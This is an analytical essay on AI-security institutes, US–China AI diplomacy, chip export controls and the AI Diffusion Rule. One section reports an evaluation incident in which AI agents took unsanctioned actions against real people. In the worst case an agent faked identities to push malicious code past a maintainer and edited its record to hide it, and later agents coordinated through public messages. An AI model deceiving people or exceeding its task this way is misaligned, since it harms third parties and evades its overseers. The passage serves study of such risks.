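The word "demonstrable" may be the main reason loss of control was left out. A tester in 2025 could show that a model helped somebody write malware, but it was much harder to show that people might become unable to stop a model. Since the attack on Hugging Face, officials could reasonably argue that agents acting outside their instructions are a demonstrable risk.

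The American omission fits the attention claim, but Lutnick's reasons for the change fit it less well. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", accusing regulators of using security as a pretext. He didn't argue that terrorists were more urgent than runaway systems. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, also sees a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. If that is right, the administration dropped loss of control from the list mostly because it was racing to compete and disliked regulation. It kept weapons on the list because it took them seriously despite its hostility to regulation.

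### The institutes' work since 2025

The British institute's work is broader than its 2025 publicity suggested. The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas, and three of them deal with systems that may not do what their operators want. *Alignment* research studies how reliably models behave as intended, and *control* research studies how people can oversee models that are somewhat misaligned. Work on *autonomy* measures whether models can do AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The other four areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, AI's influence on people and the resilience of society. The list doesn't show how the institute divides its £66 million a year, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute stopped working on misalignment when it adopted a security label.

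The institute's best-known tests began as a check on misuse. In them, an AI agent tries to break into a simulated network called a "cyber range". Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

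In July one of these tests produced evidence of a different danger. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access to learn what a capable human attacker could do with a model. Staff ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

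That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent starting afresh would do the same.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

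The institute's mistakes contributed to the incident. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and some misconfigured prompts led them to believe they could not solve the challenge within its rules. The institute can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. Still, some agents acted this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The incident is fairly good evidence that a current model will deceive people without being told to under permissive conditions, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use.

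A test that officials could justify by the fear of hackers had uncovered unprompted deception by a developer's model. This counts against the view that money spent on misuse is lost to misalignment, because the same staff, computers and access to models can serve both purposes. But the aim of imitating a human attacker had also shaped the test's safeguards. The staff had no real-time monitoring designed to catch an agent that exceeded its task. The behaviour began on 25 July, and they discovered it on 28 July only because a general security alert picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

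The tests were stopped within an hour of the alert, and the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened its controls enough by 1 October to resume most of its evaluations. The institute now warns that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

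CAISI's early published work stayed closer to its remit. In September 2025 it released an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models, and found DeepSeek's less capable and easier for an attacker to hijack. That year it also tested an American product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and found security flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Both exercises examined what an outsider could make a model do, not whether a model would exceed its instructions with no attacker involved, as happened in Britain the following summer.

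### Security language and safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to the language of security on different grounds, arguing that talk of national security and an arms race leads people to accept more danger than they otherwise would. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

Their argument starts from the *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop the idea for use in nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure the risks and let society decide how much to accept.

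No society has agreed on such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead. If the United States is in a race with China, delay looks dangerous, so a system that would fail ordinary military standards can seem worth deploying. They quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

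Khlaaf and Myers West also think that the usual tests of AI measure the wrong thing. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. AI evaluators often test a model's general capabilities, but such tests cannot show that the model is safe for choosing military targets, for example. They make this criticism of a US Defense Department task force and say that the British institute takes a similar approach. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute adds that the British institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory points towards military use of frontier models, and it considers these models a security risk in themselves.

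The criticism of general tests is persuasive, but the British case is poor evidence that security language lowered a threshold, because the institute had no threshold under its old name either. In 2023 the government said that the tests would not designate any system as safe and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

The paper also gives little support to people who want more attention to misalignment. Khlaaf and Myers West regard claims about AI systems' autonomy and intent as speculative, and they blame warnings about existential risk, along with the arms race, for displacing established safety engineering. The July incident makes it harder to treat those claims as speculative. It gives some support to their argument about safety engineering, because an ordinary hazard analysis covers what happens if a component behaves unexpectedly and might well have led engineers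 to question the open internet connection. The institute has since concluded that containment should not depend on whether a model tests its boundaries.

Defenders of the security label can reply that it brings money, access and political support that safety language did not. Besides its budget, the British institute has priority access to computing worth more than £1.5 billion, sees leading models before release and claims the backing of the prime minister's office. The new name can't explain all of this, though, because the government was already boasting in 2023 that it had invested more than any other nation in the institute's predecessor, which it described as a body for AI safety.

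The reply is more convincing for the American institute, which might not have survived under its old name because senior officials treated safety as an obstacle. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" with bipartisan support. But the institute survived with a remit that leaves out loss of control. In Britain, work on misalignment clearly continued under the security label, but it is less obvious that the work needed protection.

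### The White House accord and the talks with China

The agreements governments announced in the autumn of 2026 focused less on rogue actors than the 2025 remits had. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how developers run their companies and would do little to stop a terrorist with a downloaded model. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

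Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start talks on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. At their September summit in Washington, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

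The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the dangers that concern both countries as attacks on infrastructure, bioweapons, out-of-control agents, military use and mass surveillance. Terrorists might be behind the first two, but the others mostly involve developers, armies and the two governments. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help if one government mistook the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face at first made that mistake about OpenAI's agents. A hotline would work only if the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

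Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out similar aims before the next summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China, but he now announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their contents or of when negotiations would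 begin.

Bessent insisted that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition. But in the same interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

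## US chip controls on China and the charge of pretext

US export policy had pursued an American lead for years before Bessent called it the best defence against Chinese models. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China responded with a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), accusing Washington of using nonproliferation controls to protect its technological leadership. The complaint made the motive claim about a specific policy, and both governments put their positions in writing.

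### The October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, announced the controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips or anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. The rules also covered some goods made outside the United States and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission.

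Exporters also needed a licence to supply those factories. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories (a "presumption of denial") and would judge applications for multinational-owned factories case by case. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working-memory chips of 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with at least 128 layers.

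The bureau justified the controls by saying that China used these chips to produce advanced military systems "including weapons of mass destruction", to speed up military planning and improve autonomous weapons, and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his aim was to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services", and nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned terrorists.

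Rogue actors had only a small part in the rules. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *BIS significantly restricts Chinese access to advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items*, notes that the rules also dealt with exports to Iran, North Korea, Russia and other heavily restricted countries, but describes the rules as "specifically aimed" at China. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, reports in *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* that the bureau widened two product categories controlled for "anti-terrorism" reasons. "Anti-terrorism" is one of the department's standard codes for why it controls an item, so its use here is weak evidence of what officials feared in 2022.

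### China's complaint and the American reply

China's commerce ministry had already complained about export controls in December 2021, when it accused "individual countries" of using "fabricated excuses" to interfere in trade, the South China Morning Post reported. On 12 December 2022 China asked the WTO for consultations with the United States, the first step in a formal dispute.

In its 2022 request for WTO consultations (*Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China*), China starts from the principle that export controls should promote global security and respect nonproliferation commitments. It argues that Washington misuses them, and points out that the US control list has about 2,800 entries. It counts roughly 1,800 under international arrangements such as the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

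Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, quotes the English text of China's allegation that the United States restricts civilian goods and commercial companies "to preserve its technology edge". In a 2023 revision, China called the controls "a disguised restriction on trade based on political and economic motivations".

The United States replied in January 2023 that it had acted to protect its national security. It wrote that such issues are "political matters not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement", and claimed the authority to decide what its security required. In that reply, the United States denied that the WTO could examine the charge but did not say whether the charge was true. TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) reports that a spokesman for the US Trade Representative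 had already told China that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum". No panel has heard the case, and the USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending.

China had some reason to suspect a pretext. Days before it filed its WTO dispute over the chip controls, a WTO panel had rejected an American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a security measure. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) cites James Bacchus, a former WTO appeals judge, who said the security reason given for the tariffs was to protect American manufacturers from a global glut of metal. The United States rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs. But an earlier administration had imposed them, and metal tariffs are weak evidence of why officials restricted chips.

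The WTO has a legal test that comes close to a test for pretext. Its rules let a government take measures it considers necessary for its "essential security interests" if they concern military supplies, for example, or respond to a war or other international emergency. Panels leave most of that judgement to the government but check that it is acting in good faith, partly by asking whether the measure could plausibly serve the stated interest. Saudi Arabia failed this check in 2020, when it cited terrorism and extremism to justify refusing to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television. The panel could not see how that refusal protected against either threat.

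Jaffe expects the United States to pass the good-faith check, since withholding chips is obviously connected to limiting what an army can do with them. He mentions reports that the Chinese military obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Proving an emergency would be harder, and he calls the overall case close. Even an American victory would settle little about motive, because a government could adopt a measure purely for commercial reasons and still pass the check if the measure might also protect its security.

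### Four questions about motive

A stricter test must compare the reasons officials gave with what they did. The table lists four questions and how to read the answers.

| Question | Answer that suggests pretext | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| What did officials say the aim was? | One thing in public and another in private | The same thing to every audience |
| Does the scope fit the stated danger? | The policy binds people who pose no such danger, or misses the likeliest route | It covers those who pose the danger and few others |
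| Do exceptions follow danger or money? | Officials relax the policy for a payment or a trade concession | They relax it when the danger falls |
| Would the policy make sense without the stated reason? | It would look much the same | It would cost its authors a good deal and gain them little |

These questions have to be asked separately about each stated reason, because officials could be sincere about the Chinese army and insincere about human rights. The fourth question also needs care, since a policy with two good reasons would survive the loss of either, even if both were true.

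### What officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the aim of the controls three weeks before they appeared, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the United States had once tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield.

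On 13 October the bureau said at a public briefing that the new controls reflected this approach, and it repeated Sullivan's phrase about the lead. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, recorded the remark in advice to its clients. The remark is probably the best single piece of evidence about motive, because it refers specifically to these rules and comes from the agency that issued them, whereas the speech alone might have been one adviser's opinion.

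The law that authorises the controls also aims to maintain US leadership. The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* lists the dangers that controls should address, including weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. A separate paragraph states that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. A later section orders the president to maintain that leadership when using his powers under the law.

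China cites both the speech and the statute as proof of misuse, but the speech supports its case better. In the statute's paragraph on leadership, Congress also wrote that American companies have to be competitive in world markets, and it told officials to check that export controls don't harm the country's lead. Congress was partly warning against excessive controls, which can make exporters lose customers and the money they would have spent on research.

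US officials emphasized different aims on different occasions, but they stated all of them publicly within a month. The October announcement focused on weapons and human rights and mentioned technological leadership only briefly, while Sullivan and the bureau's briefing stressed the US lead in technology. A secret memorandum might still show that officials privately dismissed the military reasons, but none has surfaced in the WTO dispute, where China would have had strong reason to use it.

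### Whom the controls cover

The controls affect many Chinese buyers besides the armed forces. They cover chips sold to online shops as well as to missile laboratories, and the presumption of denial applied to every Chinese-owned factory above the technical thresholds, including those that made phone parts.

This breadth has a reasonable defence. The same chip can serve a company or an army, and a civilian buyer can pass it on. Bureau officials complained in 2022 that host governments sometimes prevented them from checking who was using American goods. If nobody can verify the user, a ban limited to military buyers may be easy to evade.

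The defence has no obvious limit. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained under the world trade agreement that preceded the WTO that the United States was restricting goods because they might add to a country's "war potential", a standard that almost any product could meet. The complaint failed by 17 votes to 1. If any advance in Chinese AI counts as a military danger, controls of any breadth will fit that danger, so their scope can no longer show whether the stated reason is sincere.

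The fit is worse for weapons of mass destruction, because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Chip controls might make it harder for China to improve its arsenal, but that aim, though legitimate for a rival, is different from stopping proliferation. Toner's point about eight chips in a basement applies to terrorists, since rules aimed at supercomputers and chip factories barely affect anyone working on that scale.

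### The H200 sales

Exceptions are informative because officials have to decide what they will accept in return. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The bureau changed its rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exporters had to meet several conditions:

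- Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for use at home.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips had to pay a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

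Screening buyers addresses the danger that officials cited in 2022. The cap of one chip for China for every two at home protects the US position relative to China, which suits Sullivan's aim, but an army that needs a few thousand chips could get them well within the cap. The tariff does nothing for security, because an H200 is equally useful to a weapons designer whether or not the US Treasury has received a quarter of its declared value. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the arrangement sent the chips through the United States, which allowed the government to collect the tariff.

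Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs the bureau, defended the change partly by arguing that controls should evolve with technology. This is fair, since a chip gives its owner less of an advantage as better ones appear. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips and that the administration never approved sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips. But Kessler also said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a commercial aim. Nvidia had lobbied for months before the decision. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve licences faster.

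The administration made another exception as part of a trade deal. In September 2025 it had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50% stake. Jaffe reports that it then agreed to pause this rule for a year in exchange for China easing its own controls on critical minerals. A subsidiary that could pass chips to a blacklisted parent was just as much of a risk during the pause. But some of the minerals have military uses, so Washington was partly exchanging one security interest for another, which makes the deal harder to call a sale.

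Few H200s reached their buyers at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more customers were receiving licences but deliveries remained negligible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, including products other than the H200. If the tariff had applied to the full value of these sales, the US government would have collected about $600 million. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

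In 2022 China accused Washington of blocking normal trade in chips, but by 2026 it was itself keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to sell. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic processors, had not let them in.

### The November 2026 rule

The bureau tightened American policy again on 16 November 2026, releasing a rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad through the cloud. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give certain foreign companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.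 The bureau also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a three-tier scheme for chip exports worldwide that it had never enforced.

The new rule takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register. It fits the stated danger better than the 2022 rules did in one respect, because it closes a route that a Chinese military contractor could have used without importing chips. It also puts embargoed states and China under the same limit. But 750 chips is more than ninety times the number Toner imagines in a basement, so the threshold makes sense for companies and governments that want to run AI on a large scale, and little sense for a terrorist cell.

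The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia replied that other customers would buy the chips, so its total revenue would not fall. If the government thought it was risking a loss even roughly as large as Jefferies forecast, the tariff money looks trivial by comparison. An administration interested only in income from chip sales would not have issued this rule.

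### The policy without its stated reasons

If American officials cared only about commercial success, and not about China's army or its treatment of its citizens, they would still have reason to deny China the machinery for making advanced chips, because this holds back future competitors. They would have much less reason to ban sales of finished chips, which earn American companies money and keep Chinese customers dependent on them. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument for years. The ban on finished chips, the part of the 2022 policy that matters most for AI, is therefore difficult to explain as protectionism, although China called it that when it filed its complaint.

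A wish to stay ahead in AI itself, for military or political reasons, explains the whole 2022 package better than a commercial motive does, because the US restricted both machinery and finished chips and was willing to give up sales. The H200 policy fits a commercial motive more easily, since it lets American companies sell an older product, keeps the best ones at home and brings in revenue. The two decisions came from different administrations and should be judged separately.

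The controls would look almost the same without the fear of terrorists, Iran or North Korea. Washington already restricted exports to Iran and North Korea, and the technical limits in the 2022 rules follow from what Chinese companies could buy or build.

### An openly declared lead

China's word "disguised" is hard to justify, because its best evidence is a speech that the White House published and a law that anyone can read. The US government openly said it wanted the largest possible lead, so it was not hiding that aim behind another reason. The charge is stronger against the H200 arrangement, because Kessler spoke of "protecting national security" while his government attached a tariff that does nothing to protect it. But that payment was also public, so the arrangement mostly shows that officials were willing to accept some of the risk they had warned about in exchange for money and market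 share.

China's complaint would be stronger if it challenged how US law defines national security instead of US motives. The law treats technological leadership as part of national security, so a measure that preserves the lead counts as a security measure whether or not it prevents any particular harm. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, concludes that over the past decade export controls have grown from a specialised nonproliferation tool into a way for great powers to keep economic advantages. The term "export controls" can therefore mislead people about this newer use even when nobody intends to deceive them.

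The American lead may still be worth defending on safety grounds. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead can allow more caution, so someone could support the chip controls solely to reduce the danger from careless development. That argument is about how two great powers behave towards each other, and terrorists' intentions are irrelevant to it. It depends on whether American developers would use the extra time for safety and on how Beijing would react.

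Defenders of the chip controls can still cite the risk from rogue actors. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and Russian businesses already rely heavily on Qwen and DeepSeek. If the controls slow Chinese developers, they may also delay the models that a terrorist or an embargoed state can download. The effect could be real, but the argument applies equally to American companies that publish weights, and it supports limits on releasing dangerous models in any country. It would be a strange reason to deny a Chinese company chips for models that it keeps to itself, so controls this broad need a justification specific to China.

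### China's own export controls

China's objections in principle are hard to reconcile with its own practice. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and peace, says that China often condemns other countries for using export controls for strategic or economic ends that have little to do with nonproliferation, but that since 2020 it has used its own controls in "retaliatory and coercive" ways. A Chinese government white paper from 2021 said that the country's export control system should match its "national security and interests", wording that would also fit in the American statute.

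In December 2024, after Washington announced another round of chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in electronics and weapons. It presented the ban as a response to the American measures and eased some of these restrictions after the trade deal of late 2025. China was as open about its purpose as Sullivan had been, and as ready as Trump to relax a control for something in return. Its complaint about the American rules could be right even if it does the same, but its conduct makes it unlikely that either government would welcome a WTO panel that looked closely at why countries restrict exports.

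## Developing countries, the AI Diffusion Rule and the nuclear precedent

In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including every developing country. One critic later compared it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and bars the others from having them. Governments and scholars have argued for decades about whether that treaty is fair, and many of their arguments apply to AI.

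### The nuclear bargain and its critics

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which had all tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and get two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to help one another do so. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

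India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995, its members had in effect made the five nuclear powers' arsenals permanent. He also asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it had kept the peace for Western countries.

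In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined the usual Western reasons for fearing that poorer countries would get the bomb: they could not afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, and their governments lacked the technical skill or political maturity to keep it safe. He found the same faults in the established powers. American bombers, for example, had crashed with nuclear weapons on board. He concluded that Western talk of proliferation assumes that Western states are responsible and others are not.

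Gusterson's criticism undermines the case for watching only new nuclear states, but it doesn't show that more nuclear states would be safe. If even rich and experienced countries have accidents, each new arsenal probably adds to the danger. The case for watching only newcomers is also weak in AI, as the break-ins by American companies' AI agents in 2026 showed.

### China's resolution on peaceful uses

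In 2021 China took the language of Article IV to the United Nations and applied it to technology in general. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in exchanges of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It expresses concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and urges governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations. It also asks the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The resolution is not binding and does not mention AI.

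The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions and 30 members not voting. The resolution won a clear majority of the yes-or-no votes, but only about two in five of the UN's 193 members supported it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors, among them Algeria, Ethiopia and Pakistan. At least seven of the 27, including China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba, were on the American list of arms-embargoed countries in 2026.

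In a 2022 United Nations report of governments' positions, China wrote that some states used nonproliferation, national security and human rights as "pretexts" for suppressing foreign governments and companies. It named AI and semiconductors among the affected fields, six months before the United States restricted chip sales to China. Export control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are informal clubs of supplier countries that agree on which goods need a licence. China accepted that these groups do useful work, but it wanted importing countries to help decide what they control, and suggested that the General Assembly explore a new system open to all countries.

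The United States replied that the resolution would "address a problem that does not exist". It said that export controls apply to 1% or less of world trade and that officials refuse less than 10% of licence applications. The Netherlands and Norway rejected the idea that governments must choose between controls and peaceful trade. New Zealand acknowledged that developing countries may worry about access, but argued that exporters share sensitive goods more readily when controls reassure them about how buyers will use the goods. Several of these governments pointed out that the Security Council already requires every country to keep such goods from terrorists.

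The low refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies seldom apply for licences they expect officials to refuse and the figures predate the chip controls of October 2022. But some of the complaints had little to do with nonproliferation. Cuba reported that the American embargo had cost three of its chemical companies about $4.2 million in the first seven months of 2021, but the United States imposed that embargo decades ago over a wider political dispute.

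The disagreement doesn't divide rich countries neatly from poor ones either. Mexico told the UN that it supports the export control groups and has joined several of them since 2014. India joined three of the four main groups between 2016 and 2018. India's change of position suggests that some of the resentment behind the phrase "nuclear apartheid" came from being shut out of the groups that make the rules, and that membership can reduce it.

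The UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution under the same title in December 2022 and a third in December 2024. Six weeks later the United States announced its worldwide limits on chips, which gave China a much better example for its complaint than Cuba's.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, begins with the dangers of AI models in the wrong hands. Drawing on American intelligence assessments, it lists military and intelligence uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, and help for "non-experts" who want to build weapons of mass destruction. The last is an official example of the rogue-actor framing. The bureau also cites the passage in the export control law that ties national security to American technological leadership, and acknowledges that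 AI could improve access to healthcare and education and help with food supply.

The legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides countries into three groups. The table gives the chip limits in approximate numbers of Nvidia H100s.

| Group | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | No fixed national limit | Allowed, if stored securely |
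| Most other countries | Licences normally granted up to 50,000 per country for 2025–2027, then refused | Normally refused to local companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licences normally refused | Normally refused |

The rule allowed some exceptions for the middle group. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. A single buyer could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies that passed a security review would get their own allowances outside the national cap.

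All 18 allies are rich, but so are some countries in the middle group, which included Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. The basic cap did not depend on population, so India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same cap as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000.

The cap would have changed little for the poorest countries. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The cap would have affected larger and richer countries more. If Epoch AI's 1.6% share for India applies to the worldwide total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, India has about 270,000, more than five times the basic cap. Many of those chips might not have counted, either because they arrived before 2025 or because they belong to American companies that could have qualified for separate allowances. Even so, an Indian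 company that wanted to train a leading model could reasonably have worried about the limit.

The caps were poorly suited to the danger from non-experts. The exception for small orders alone allowed more than two hundred times as many chips as the eight in Toner's basement example. The controls on weights were no better suited, because they covered only closed models and exempted any that were no more capable than the best open-weight model already published. A terrorist could still download an open-weight model, however dangerous, while a hospital company in Kenya would normally have been unable to get the weights of a more capable closed model.

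The exemption for published models is defensible, because nobody can recall them and requiring a licence for something freely available would achieve nothing. But with it, the bureau left open the route a terrorist would most likely take, while restricting more than a hundred countries that few people suspected of helping terrorists.

The bureau was more revealing in its public explanation, where it said it wanted to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the "largest clusters" of chips. Caps of 50,000 chips suit that purpose because they limit how many countries can host frontier AI projects.

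### Protests and withdrawal

The rule was due to take practical effect on 15 May 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the affected countries strongly opposed it, as did chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, which argued that buyers might turn to China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on American AI. A European Commission spokesman objected to the "second-tier status" the rule would have given dozens of countries, and said EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

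These objections helped defeat the rule, but they were only partly about fairness to developing countries. The companies wanted to sell more chips, and the Commission was defending its own members. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that on 13 May the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

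Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, later raised the complaint about hierarchy in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). He accepts that chip controls may serve legitimate security interests, but objects that one government sorted the world's countries into tiers without their consent, and that those in the middle tier had no right to an explanation and nowhere to appeal. He compares this with the nuclear treaty, which many developing countries saw as a way to lock in an existing hierarchy.

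The AI Diffusion Rule was more one-sided than the nuclear treaty. Countries chose whether to join the treaty, and those that gave up nuclear weapons got promises in return. Countries in the rule's middle tier had signed nothing and could get more chips only by meeting American conditions. But the rule was also easier to change. The treaty permanently defined its privileged group by a cutoff date, while American officials could revise their list of allies at any time and dropped the rule within four months.

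### From rationing to selling

After the withdrawal, older and narrower controls remained. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters still needed licences to sell advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. Most other countries could buy the chips without a licence.

The US government's stated aim also became more openly competitive. Its *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. On that view, a developing country that buys American chips helps the United States win. A July 2025 executive order accordingly promoted the export of American AI technology. Developing countries gained better access as customers, but the United States could change the terms.

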